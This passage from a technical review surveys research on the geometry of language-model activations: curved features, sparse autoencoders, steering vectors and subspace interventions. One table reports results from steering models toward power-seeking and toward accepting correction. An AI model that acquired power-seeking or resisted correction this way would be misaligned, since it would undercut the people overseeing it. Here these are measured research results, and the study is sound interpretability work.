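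Each circle lies in a plane, so these features occupy a small linear subspace. Some computations on them are also linear. For example, moving four days ahead means rotating the circle by four sevenths of a turn, and one matrix can do this for every starting day. But if the number of days also varies, the angle depends on the input, so no single affine map is enough.

There may also be few activations on the circle between one weekday and the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took 16-token excerpts from web text, each ending in a weekday, and projected the activation of the last token onto the plane of the circle. The points were scattered. To find out why, the researchers replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removed any shift that the preceding text caused in all seven days alike. They concluded that context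 mainly shifts the weekdays together and doesn't systematically turn a day towards its neighbours.

Activations from ordinary text therefore seem to fall into seven separate regions rather than a continuous ring. The tangent to the ring at "Monday" points towards "Tuesday", through a gap that contains few real activations, so a map's accuracy there hardly matters for ordinary text. The seven days are still no easier to fit than a full ring, because the earlier calculation with clock dials gives an R² of zero for both seven evenly spaced points and a full circle.

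Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix. A simple helix places the number n at

(n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

The first coordinate grows steadily while the other two trace a circle once every T numbers. With T = 10, numbers with the same last digit have the same position on the circle. This helix fits in three dimensions, and each additional period adds two more, so a helix with a handful of periods still lies in a small linear subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions.

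Adding 3 to every number takes one affine map, which shifts the first coordinate by 3 and rotates the circle by a fixed angle. Adding two variable numbers requires something else. If their angles are α and β, the cosine for the sum is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

No affine function of the two helices can compute the products on the right-hand side. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the helices with a "Clock" algorithm based on this kind of trigonometry. They also find that the helix plays a causal role in addition and subtraction.

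*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports more curves and surfaces in Llama-3.1-8B, for concepts such as age, temperature and colour. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface (a paraboloid), with hue changing around the bowl. Bhalla and colleagues used template sentences in which little besides the concept changed. This makes the shape easy to see, but it is unclear how much of it remains when everything else varies too. They also consider it an open question whether these shapes are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.

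Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a possible reason for models to use such shapes. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, they argue that the cosine similarity between two activations may reflect the length of the shortest path between them along the manifold. Similar colours would then have similar activations, and the path from one colour to another would pass through the colours in between.

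### Counting characters and comparing numbers

The most detailed study of a curved feature is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines end in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to keep track of how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

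The model stores the character count along a curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, so the averages lie mostly in a small linear subspace. Within those six dimensions, they follow a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three. The 95% figure applies only to the averages, since individual activations also vary for many other reasons.

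Storing 150 counts along a curve in six dimensions is a compromise between using a straight line and giving each count its own perpendicular direction. The curve keeps nearby counts distinguishable and their activations similar in length. A straight line would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable despite noise, so activations for high counts would be much larger than those for low ones. The model also rescales its activations before each attention part and MLP, which would squeeze the far end of the line together. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

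Gurnee and colleagues started with an ideal set of vectors representing counts, in which each vector is similar only to those of neighbouring counts, and projected it into a few dimensions. After the projection, vectors for counts slightly further apart had negative cosine similarity, and vectors for counts further apart still had positive similarity again. The researchers call this pattern ringing and also found it in the model's own activations.

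The curve also lets the model detect the end of a line by comparing the current count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve. An attention head can rotate the counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger width. If both quantities lay along straight lines, attention's dot product would multiply them and keep growing with the count, with no peak near the end of the line. Before the rotation, the cosine between matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25. In the head's own space, it was close to 1 at the head's offset. Several heads use different offsets, which together give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

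The rotation is linear, so a single matrix can rotate the whole curve correctly, without a local map fitted to each count. But if a step had to straighten the curve, no affine map could do it without discarding some of the curve's dimensions.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a similar problem and found a simpler solution. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. PCA showed that the activations for the numbers were curved, yet the model's comparison relied largely on one direction per number. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the activation then contains

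v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂).

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ are possibly nonlinear functions. The relevant part of the activation lies in a plane in a 3,584-dimensional space, and a straight line across that plane separates cases where the first number is larger from cases where the second is.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Hindupur and colleagues replaced the activation's component along them with the component from a different prompt. Suppose the model is comparing 3 with 10 and receives the component from a comparison of 60 with 10. When the replacement works, the model answers 3, because it has copied the position of the larger number (first) rather than the number itself. The same approach partly explained comparisons of three numbers, although the direction for the second number had little effect at the position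 they examined.

The two studies don't conflict, because they describe different operations. Attention needs a dot product that peaks at a particular difference, and a curve helps produce that peak. To decide which of two numbers is larger, the model can add them along separate directions and have an MLP finish the comparison. Haiku does something similar at the end of the line-breaking task. It represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary then separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, that boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

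Even in Qwen, the computation is not affine. Hindupur and colleagues found six MLP neurons that compare the numbers or detect ranges within limited regions of the plane, and six in the next layer that combine the results into an overall answer. The functions f₁ and f₂ also matter for maps between models. If one model stored a number's size as y and another as log y, both would encode it along a straight line, but no affine map could convert one encoding exactly into the other.

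Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to ordered concepts that don't repeat, which excludes weekdays. They show that changing these directions is enough to change the answer, but not that the directions are necessary. The model might be able to compute the same answer in other ways, including some that use the curve.

### How sparse autoencoders divide up a curve

A sparse autoencoder should in principle describe a curve in a small subspace easily, because a group of directions that spans the subspace could rebuild every point on the curve. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when the same small group of directions rebuilds the whole curve. They prove that an idealised sparse decoder achieves capture if its dictionary contains such a group, reconstruction is accurate and the directions overlap little enough. For a curve in a plane, this last condition requires the cosine between any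 two directions in the dictionary to be below 1/3.

Two other outcomes are possible. In shattering, different features respond to different stretches of the curve, and few are active together. In dilution, many overlapping features respond along the curve, and no small group accounts for all of it. Bhalla and colleagues first produced all three outcomes in artificial data, made from sparse sums of 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions. Capture worked best when the autoencoder could use about four features at a time. The shapes shattered when it could use fewer and became diluted when it could use more.

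They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the curves compactly. The reconstruction of each curve kept improving as more features were allowed, even when there were already many more features than the curve has dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. The ten character-count features that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku behave similarly. Each covers a range of counts, and the two or three active at a time locate the current count on the curve.

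Curved representations weaken the evidence that feature catalogues provide for linear encoding. A feature that responds to counts between 35 and 55 looks like a concept with its own direction, but it may be a short, nearly straight piece of a curve. A researcher who examines features one at a time would count ten linear features where the model has a single curved one.

Researchers can try to group the features that belong to the same curve afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions of these features need not have high cosine similarity, so grouping features by direction worked poorly, and grouping them by when they are active worked better. They fitted a model of which features tend to be active together or exclude each other, allowing for how often each is active overall. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a surface for uncertainty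 in scientific measurements that nobody had specified in advance. They still describe the approach as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

### Splitting activations into straight and curved parts

The studies so far begin with a concept and look for its shape. *How to track your tangent space* tries to measure how much of a whole activation is straight, without first choosing a concept. Its starting point is a weaker form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of two kinds of terms:

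h = Σ aⱼcⱼ + Σ pᵣ.

Each cⱼ is the direction of a linearly encoded concept, aⱼ is that concept's strength, and each pᵣ is a point on a curved feature such as a circle. By the tangent test described earlier, each cⱼ lies in the tangent space at h. A point on a circle centred at the origin is perpendicular to the circle's tangent at that point. So if the terms occupy perpendicular subspaces, projecting h onto the tangent space at h should keep the linear terms and remove the circular ones.

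Take an activation with one linear concept at strength 2 and one circular feature at angle θ:

h = (2, cos θ, sin θ).

The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, −sin θ, cos θ) span its tangent space. Projecting h onto that space gives (2, 0, 0), and the remainder, called the normal part, is (0, cos θ, sin θ). The split is exact here and requires knowing only the tangent space.

The researchers first tested the method on a network small enough to check. The network had a 16-dimensional latent space, in which it both added numbers modulo 53 and reproduced a list of eight values, only two of which were nonzero. It solved the addition with two circles, which occupied four dimensions, while the list occupied eight. When the researchers kept only the tangent part of each activation, the network reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its accuracy on addition fell to chance. When they kept only the normal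 part, it added perfectly but reproduced the list badly.

This demonstration is convincing, but the conditions were favourable. The network had enough dimensions to keep everything in perpendicular directions, and its curves were almost perfect circles centred on the origin. Estimating tangent spaces from neighbouring activations worked less well than the pushforward, because some neighbours came from other flat pieces.

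The method is less reliable for other shapes. On the parabola of points (t, t²), every point except the origin keeps at least 8/9 of its squared length when projected onto its own tangent line, so the method would classify the parabola as mostly straight. It can also classify a flat set as partly curved if the set misses the origin. For example, the points (t, 1) form a straight line with tangent direction (1, 0), so the projection discards the constant second coordinate, although an affine map could handle it. The paper presents the split as a heuristic. It also reports that measuring from the origin in LLaMA worked slightly better than measuring from the other centres tested, including the mean activation.

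The researchers then applied the split to three language models, using the pushforward. To see what information each part contained, they passed it through the J-lens, the averaged Jacobian that turns an activation into a ranking of words. For each example, they looked in the ranking for a word that the model should represent internally, such as an intermediate result in a calculation or the correct spelling of a misspelt word. The table gives the median of that word's best rank across layers for the full activation, the tangent part and the normal part, with lower numbers being better.

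| Task | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 5 / 3 / 12,723 | 15 / 29 / 19 | 16 / 23 / 104 |
| Arithmetic | 35 / 6 / 12,942 | 7 / 26 / 3 | 7 / 17 / 16 |
| Several languages | 6 / 5 / 704 | 9 / 7 / 48 | 3 / 3 / 41 |
| Typing errors | 65.5 / 30.5 / 3,923.5 | 14.5 / 9 / 165.5 | 2 / 1 / 539.5 |
| Rhymes | 1.5 / 1.5 / 6,471 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 47 |
| Unstated concepts | 2,658 / 776 / 20,893 | 1,461.5 / 945 / 2,931 | 114.5 / 71.5 / 923.5 |

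For languages, typing errors, rhymes and unstated concepts, the tangent part did at least as well as the full activation in all three models. Removing the normal part apparently removed noise. The main exception is arithmetic, where the tangent part did much worse than the full activation in OLMo and LLaMA. In OLMo, the normal part alone did better than either. We would expect this if these models store numbers on circles or helices. The tangent part also did worse on two-step facts in OLMo and LLaMA, and known circular representations don't explain this.

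Qwen fits the explanation less well, since its tangent part improved arithmetic from rank 35 to rank 6. This is consistent with Hindupur and colleagues' finding that a Qwen model compares numbers along single directions. However, the tasks are different, and the arithmetic test had only 25 examples. The J-lens is also a linear map, so it may be better at reading straight features than curved ones. A feature it misses could still matter to the model's nonlinear layers.

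The results also depend on how one estimates the tangent space and measures angles. In OLMo, the tangent spaces estimated from the pushforward and from neighbouring activations had little in common. The neighbour-based spaces contained about 98% of each activation's squared length, so projecting onto them changed almost nothing. In LLaMA, measuring angles after whitening the activations made the normal part far more informative, improving its average rank over the six tasks from 278.5 to 86.7. An invertible linear map keeps tangent vectors tangent, but it can change the sizes of an activation's tangent and normal parts, so these sizes depend partly on the chosen coordinates. The table is therefore better evidence that straight features carry much of the readable information than of how much they carry.

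### Whether context adds a constant vector

If context and concept contributed separately to an activation, a given context would add the same vector to every word. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested something close to this in 23 models. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others, which drew attention to such things as a word's category, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. For a word w and context τ, the displacement is

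φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀),

where r is the word's activation and τ₀ is the neutral sentence. Under the constant-offset picture, φ would depend on τ but not on w.

The displacements differed in both length and direction. Their first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of their variance, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates. However, PCA normally subtracts the mean first, and the mean displacement is the best constant offset. If the mean was subtracted here, the low figure shows that departures from this offset point in many directions, but the offset itself could still be large.

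Hu and colleagues' other measure, which is more informative here, is the mean squared angle between the displacements and their average direction. It was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees. If all the displacements were equally long and at that angle, a constant vector would account for roughly 40% to 60% of their total squared length. It would then be a useful first approximation that leaves out about half of the effect of context.

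What it leaves out is partly systematic. Words for concrete things were displaced in more consistent directions than abstract words, with rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and deviation from the average direction. Words whose meanings have many close neighbours moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. These correlations are modest, so most of the variation is unexplained, but they appeared at all three depths in all four models for which Hu and colleagues report them.

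Weekdays seem to behave differently, since context mostly shifted all seven together. Both results can be right. Weekdays are similar words that occur in similar sentences, and the weekday study measured them only in the plane of their circle, while Hu and colleagues chose words with a wide range of meanings. A constant offset may work well for related concepts but badly across the vocabulary, as a local approximation would.

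Even so, unequal displacements don't rule out a single affine map. Suppose a context turns every neutral activation r(w, τ₀) into Ar(w, τ₀) + b. The displacement is then

φ(w, τ) = (A − I)r(w, τ₀) + b,

where I is the identity matrix. This varies from word to word unless A = I. For instance, A could stretch the direction that encodes concreteness, and the context would then move concrete and abstract words by different amounts. The measurements therefore count against a constant offset, but only fitting A and testing it on new words would show how much of the remaining half a global affine map can explain.

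## Evidence from changing activations

Probes and shape measurements describe activations but do not show whether the model uses the properties they describe. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model runs and observe the output. The standard edits apply the same affine map to every activation, so the results are also evidence of how well a single map works for the whole latent space.

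### Adding and projecting

The most common edit adds a vector. Researchers average the activations of texts that show some behaviour to get r⁺, do the same for texts without it to get r⁻, and take the difference r = r⁺ − r⁻. For a chosen strength α, the edited activation is

h′ = h + αr.

This is an affine map whose matrix is the identity. It shifts all activations by the same vector and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

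Projection instead removes the part of the activation that lies along r:

h′ = h − Ph, with P = rrᵀ/‖r‖².

This map is linear because it has no constant term. It sets every activation's component along r to zero, which makes sense only if a zero component means that the behaviour is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) objected in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that typical activations often lie far from the origin, and that most behaviours are usually present to some degree.

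Suppose texts without the behaviour have an average activation of (5, 1) and texts with it have an average of (7, 1), so that r = (2, 0). Projection turns an activation of (7, 3) into (0, 3). It moves the activation seven units, when two would have brought it to the neutral level. Marshall and colleagues therefore use r⁻ as a reference point:

h′ = h − Ph + Pr⁻ + αr.

In the example, every activation's first coordinate becomes 5 + 2α, which equals the neutral average at α = 0 and the average for the behaviour at α = 1. The edit is affine, with the matrix I − P and the constant Pr⁻ + αr. Unlike plain addition, it sets the component along r to the same value for a given α, however strongly the original text showed the behaviour.

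The position of the origin is also somewhat arbitrary. Adding a fixed vector to all of a layer's activations, then subtracting it before any later component uses them, would not change what the model computes. The corrected edit would have the same effect after this change, but plain projection would not, because the origin would have moved relative to the data.

Marshall and colleagues tested ten models and found that the affine edit controlled the output more consistently than addition. In one recurrent network, which is not a Transformer, projection alone produced nonsense while the affine edit produced coherent text. Projection had worked in several other models, so how much the constant term matters depends on the model.

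Both edits treat the two groups of texts as if they differed only in their averages. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that matching the averages is enough if the aim is to stop affine classifiers from telling the groups apart with the smallest squared change. A nonlinear classifier might still succeed, because the groups can keep different spreads. The paper therefore also derives an affine edit that matches covariances. For normally distributed groups with means m₁ and m₂, the edit that moves one group onto the other with the least total movement has the form

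h′ = m₂ + A(h − m₁),

where the matrix A depends on the two covariances. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. If neutral texts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the others have mean 10 and standard deviation 3, the edit is 10 + 3h. Adding the difference of means would give 10 + h, which leaves the spread too small. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that A is the identity when the covariances are equal, so plain addition is optimal in that case. If a group consists of several separate clusters, it is not normally distributed, and the best edit need not be affine at all.

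### Swapping a subspace

Researchers can also replace part of one activation with the same part of another. Let h_b come from a base text and h_s from a source text, and let the k columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors. The swap is

h′ = h_b + QQᵀ(h_s − h_b).

The result matches the source in the subspace that Q spans and the base in the orthogonal complement. For a fixed source, it is an affine function of h_b with the matrix I − QQᵀ.

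*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a way to learn Q. A researcher first proposes an algorithm that the model might follow, such as carrying a one in column addition. The algorithm predicts how the answer should change when the carry is replaced with one from another problem. Gradient descent then adjusts Q to make the edited model give that answer. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, uses a version that takes less compute because it learns only the k vectors needed for the swap. The usual score, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also uses, is the share of cases in which the edited model's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

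A successful swap supports the subspace version of the hypothesis, but it does not test whether activations inside the subspace form a flat set. If a model stores the weekday on a circle, swapping the activation's component in the circle's plane moves it from one weekday to another without passing through any point in between, so the swap would work equally well if the days lay on a line.

A learned swap can also fail even when the subspace is very large. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched for the carry in four-digit problems, using 1,024 training pairs and two versions of a model. The learned subspaces took up just over half of the available dimensions, yet the swaps produced the exact predicted answer in only 1.6% of 64 held-out pairs for one version and 12.5% for the other. The carry may have no linear subspace at that point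 in the model, the model may not use a separate carry there, or the search may have missed the right subspace.

### How simple edits compare

The largest comparison of simple methods is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It used 500 concepts, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the supervised methods learned from 144 texts written by language models.

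In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts containing the concept from texts without it. In the steering test, a language model gave the edited output three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The table averages the results over the four layers. The last column shows the share of comparisons each method won against the standard sparse autoencoder, counting ties as half.

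| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) | Wins against autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

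The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. We would expect this if the weights that measure a concept differ from the direction that changes it, as in the earlier "cat" and "happy" example. Similarly, using labelled texts to choose the autoencoder feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

High detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words, without using any activations, reached 0.914. The language model that wrote the texts probably tended to use the same characteristic words each time it wrote about a given concept.

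The difference of means beat the sparse autoencoder on both tests, but its score of 0.239 out of 2 is still low. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high, even though at test time it also just adds a multiple of one fixed vector. The difference of means therefore scored low largely because of the vector it uses, rather than because a constant shift is too crude, and a curved method would not necessarily fix that.

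For every steering method, a larger shift made the output follow the instruction less well. In the earlier layers, the concept first became more prominent as the shift grew, and then less prominent. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, so the table shows results for tuned shifts.

### One shift, different effects

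A shift changes all activations equally, but its effect on the output can differ. Let m(h) be the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour, measured as that answer's logit (its score before the softmax) minus the other answer's. For a small α,

m(h + αr) − m(h) ≈ α∇m(h)ᵀr,

where ∇m(h) is the gradient of m at h. If m were one affine function of h, the gradient would be the same everywhere and so would the effect.

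If the preference rises steadily with α, the experiment shows only that m has a positive slope along r near the tested activations and over the tested range of strengths. It doesn't determine the slopes in thousands of other directions or the shape of the activations. Suppose that sentiment is stored along a parabola, as in the earlier example, and that the model reads only the first coordinate. Adding (1, 0) would then raise the sentiment by exactly one for every text, even though the edit moves activations off the curve.

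In practice, the effects of steering vary widely between inputs and datasets. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, added differences of means at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B's chat version and tested them on 36 multiple-choice datasets. The average effect was positive, but the shift made the wanted answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had found that almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way in many datasets. It traced some of the variation to spurious factors, such as whether the wanted answer was option A or option B.

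Even when the shift works on such questions, it depends on nonlinearity in the later layers, because it has to favour "A" in some questions and "B" in others. If the later layers computed the logits of the two letters as one affine function of the activations, the shift would favour the same letter by the same amount in every question. If the wanted answer was A in half of the questions and B in the rest, the shift would help in one half and hurt in the other. So if the letters are balanced, a dataset in which only 3% of questions move the wrong way is evidence against a single affine map from the edited layer to the answer.

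These reversals show that the effect depends on the input, but not that the edited layer is curved. The vector may simply be a poor estimate of the behaviour's direction. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better on datasets where the activation differences of individual pairs pointed the same way as their average. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this kind of analysis to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio

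‖r‖² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻),

which compares the squared distance between the two averages with the total variance within the groups. Its correlation with the success of steering was 0.76. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the differences was a much weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.39 in the six models.

To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from overlapping concept directions. The ratio correlated strongly with how well r matched the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and was almost unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. This makes poor estimation a plausible cause of unreliable steering. But every artificial concept was a straight direction, so the experiment could not test whether curvature is a cause. The results from real models are only correlations.

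*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a constant shift is easy to estimate but may be too simple, while a more flexible function may fit the training texts and fail on new ones. A curved method's extra flexibility is therefore justified only if it does better than a constant shift on new texts.

### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tested one such method on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. They map each activation to 20 coordinates with a version of PCA that can use products of the original coordinates. They take a straight step in the new coordinates and map the result back, which gives a curved path through the original activation space. Finally, they add back the part of the original activation that the 20 coordinates missed.

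The table compares this method with a shift along the difference of means. The first four rows give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. The other rows give the increase in a language model's rating of the trait, out of 100.

| Concept | Phi: straight / curved | Llama: straight / curved |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 / 93.4 | 21 / 17 |
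| Seeking power | 2.9 / 14.9 | 16 / 47 |
| Knowing that it is an AI | 0.6 / 25.4 | 14 / 24 |
| Seeking wealth | 2.3 / 6.7 | 15 / 28 |
| Sadness | 85 / 100 | 15.4 / 19.5 |
| Humour | 85 / 75 | 54.9 / 28.2 |
| Excitement | 90 / 90 | 41.4 / 37.9 |
| Rudeness | 61 / 100 | 85.7 / 26.1 |

The curved method did better than the straight shift in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. It did best on multiple-choice behaviours, while the straight shift did better on three of the four traits in Llama, two of them by a wide margin. The curved method's largest gain, for accepting correction in Phi, is hard to interpret because the straight shift barely affected any behaviour in that model. Something about the straight shift's setup, such as the layer or the range of strengths, may not have suited Phi.

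Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature, and support this with a distortion ratio. They train several variational autoencoders, which compress activations into a few coordinates z and rebuild them with a decoder f. For 500 random pairs of activations per dataset, they compute

R = d_geo(z₁, z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖,

where d_geo is the length of the shortest path between the two points along the decoder's surface. They read values far above 1 as evidence against a flat space.

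The two distances in the ratio have different units. The numerator is a length in activation space, and the denominator is a length in the autoencoder's own coordinates. For example, the decoder f(z₁, z₂) = (3z₁, z₂, 0) produces a flat plane, but the ratio is 3 for points that differ only in the first coordinate and 1 for points that differ only in the second. If another autoencoder described the same plane with coordinates half as large, all the ratios would double. A high ratio or a wide range of ratios is therefore not evidence of curvature by itself.

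This matters in practice because training pulls the coordinates towards a standard spread whatever the size of the activations. Concepts with more widely spread activations can then have higher ratios without being more curved. Dividing instead by ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, the straight-line distance between the rebuilt activations, would avoid the problem. That ratio is exactly 1 on any plane and about 1.57 for opposite points on a circle. It would still depend on how accurately the decoder had learned the surface.

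Their experiment with artificial data gives clearer evidence that curvature can matter. Raval and colleagues placed two groups of points on patches of a sphere and mapped them into 512 dimensions. The sphere's radius was 10/κ, with κ between 0.1 and 20. The two methods performed similarly for κ below 2, and the straight shift deteriorated sharply above about 8. The geometry explains this. A straight step of length s along the tangent ends at a distance of

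√(r² + s²) − r

from a sphere of radius r. Before the map into 512 dimensions, a step of length 1 therefore misses by 0.005 at the largest radius, 100, and by 0.62 at the smallest, 0.5. What matters is the size of the step relative to the radius, so a shift can work well on a curved surface if it is short enough.

The size of the advantage is less certain. One measure was the distance from the edited points to their nearest training points, which was three times smaller for the curved method on strongly curved spheres. But in this experiment, the method rebuilt each point as a weighted average of training points before adding the missing part back, so its edited points were likely to stay close to the training points. On the other measure, distance to the centre of the target group, the curved method did as well or better in 72.9% of conditions.

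Raval and colleagues also grouped Llama's activations for one behaviour into clusters and found that each cluster had a different best steering direction. This is good evidence against a constant shift, but it does not exclude a full affine map, which moves an activation h by (A − I)h + b and can therefore move clusters in different directions.

### Halfway between two beliefs

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the correct intermediate output is known. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve.

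They then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by adding half the difference between the average final-layer activations for means of 700 and 300. The mean of the output moved as intended, but its variance became much too large. When they followed a curve fitted through the average activations for intermediate means, the output stayed much closer to the correct distribution.

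A straight path does not have to fail here. The log-probability of a number y under a normal distribution is −(y − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging this expression for means of 300 and 700 gives

−(y − 500)²/2σ² + constant,

which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original variance. Apart from a normalisation step, the logits are linear in the final activation, so the halfway activation should average them in just this way. The widening must therefore come from the normalisation or from outputs that are not exactly normal. The tails are a likely source. If the model gives numbers near 300 slightly too much probability when the mean is 700, and the reverse, then averaging the logits makes the distribution too wide. The straight shift did fail in this model, but its failure does not show that beliefs about a mean require a curved representation.

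Other results from the study count more directly against a global description. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only for nearby means. Sarfati and colleagues also tried adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the standard deviation, but this did not reproduce the activations for all combinations of the two, so changing the mean does not add the same vector at every standard deviation. The study used only numerical prompts, which let researchers vary a belief smoothly and check the answer, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to ordinary language.

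### Steering along a manifold

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared whole paths between two answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, and then fitted a smooth curve s(u) through the averages. With h₀ = s(u₀) and h₁ = s(u₁) as the start and end points, the two paths are

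straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁
curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁),

with t running from 0 to 1. They replaced the model's activation with 50 points along each path and recorded the output. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths it tended to jump between answers that were not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any of the days.

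To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output distributions and computed how far the outputs deviated from it along each path. They also optimised activations to make the outputs follow this second curve. The last two columns show how closely the straight path and these optimised paths matched the fitted activation curve.

| Task | Output deviation, straight | Output deviation, curved | Match to curve (R²), straight | Match to curve (R²), optimised |
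|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

This is strong evidence that the curve matters to the model's output, since the optimised paths came closer to it although the optimisation did not target it. However, both paths begin and end at the same activations and differ only in between, so someone who wants to change Monday to Thursday in one step has no reason to prefer the curved path. The experiment also replaced whole activations with averages, so it does not show how either method works on the activation of a particular text.

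The straight paths here are constant shifts, as are the main baselines used by Raval, Sarfati and their colleagues. A constant shift is only the simplest kind of affine map. If the weekdays form a perfect circle, the rotations described earlier can move every day forward by the same number of days, which a constant shift cannot do, and smaller rotations follow the circle between two days. Letters and ages lie on open curves, and there may be no affine map that moves points along those curves in the same way.

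The best path also depends on how one measures distance. Wurgaft and colleagues define the length of a path π as

∫ √(π̇ᵀG(π)π̇) dt,

where π̇ is the path's direction and speed, and the matrix G sets the cost of moving in each direction at each point. If G is the identity everywhere, the shortest paths are straight lines. If G makes movement expensive where few activations occur, the shortest paths follow the data. A third choice is roughly JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian from activations to suitably scaled outputs. Movement then costs only as much as it changes the output. The optimised paths correspond to this last choice, and their R² values of 0.47 to 0.78 mean that the two curved geometries agree only in part.

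In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learned G from the differences between the model's outputs, without labelled averages or a prescribed order of answers. On the same four tasks, their paths ended with a higher probability for the target answer than either the straight or the fitted path. Their output deviation was better than that of the alternatives by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but worse than that of the best alternative for letters and ages. They claim only that a learned, low-dimensional approximation can be useful for steering. They do not claim that a true smooth manifold exists in the model, because their data consist of a few hundred facts per task, each in about 21 wordings.

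## Evidence from affine maps fitted inside one model

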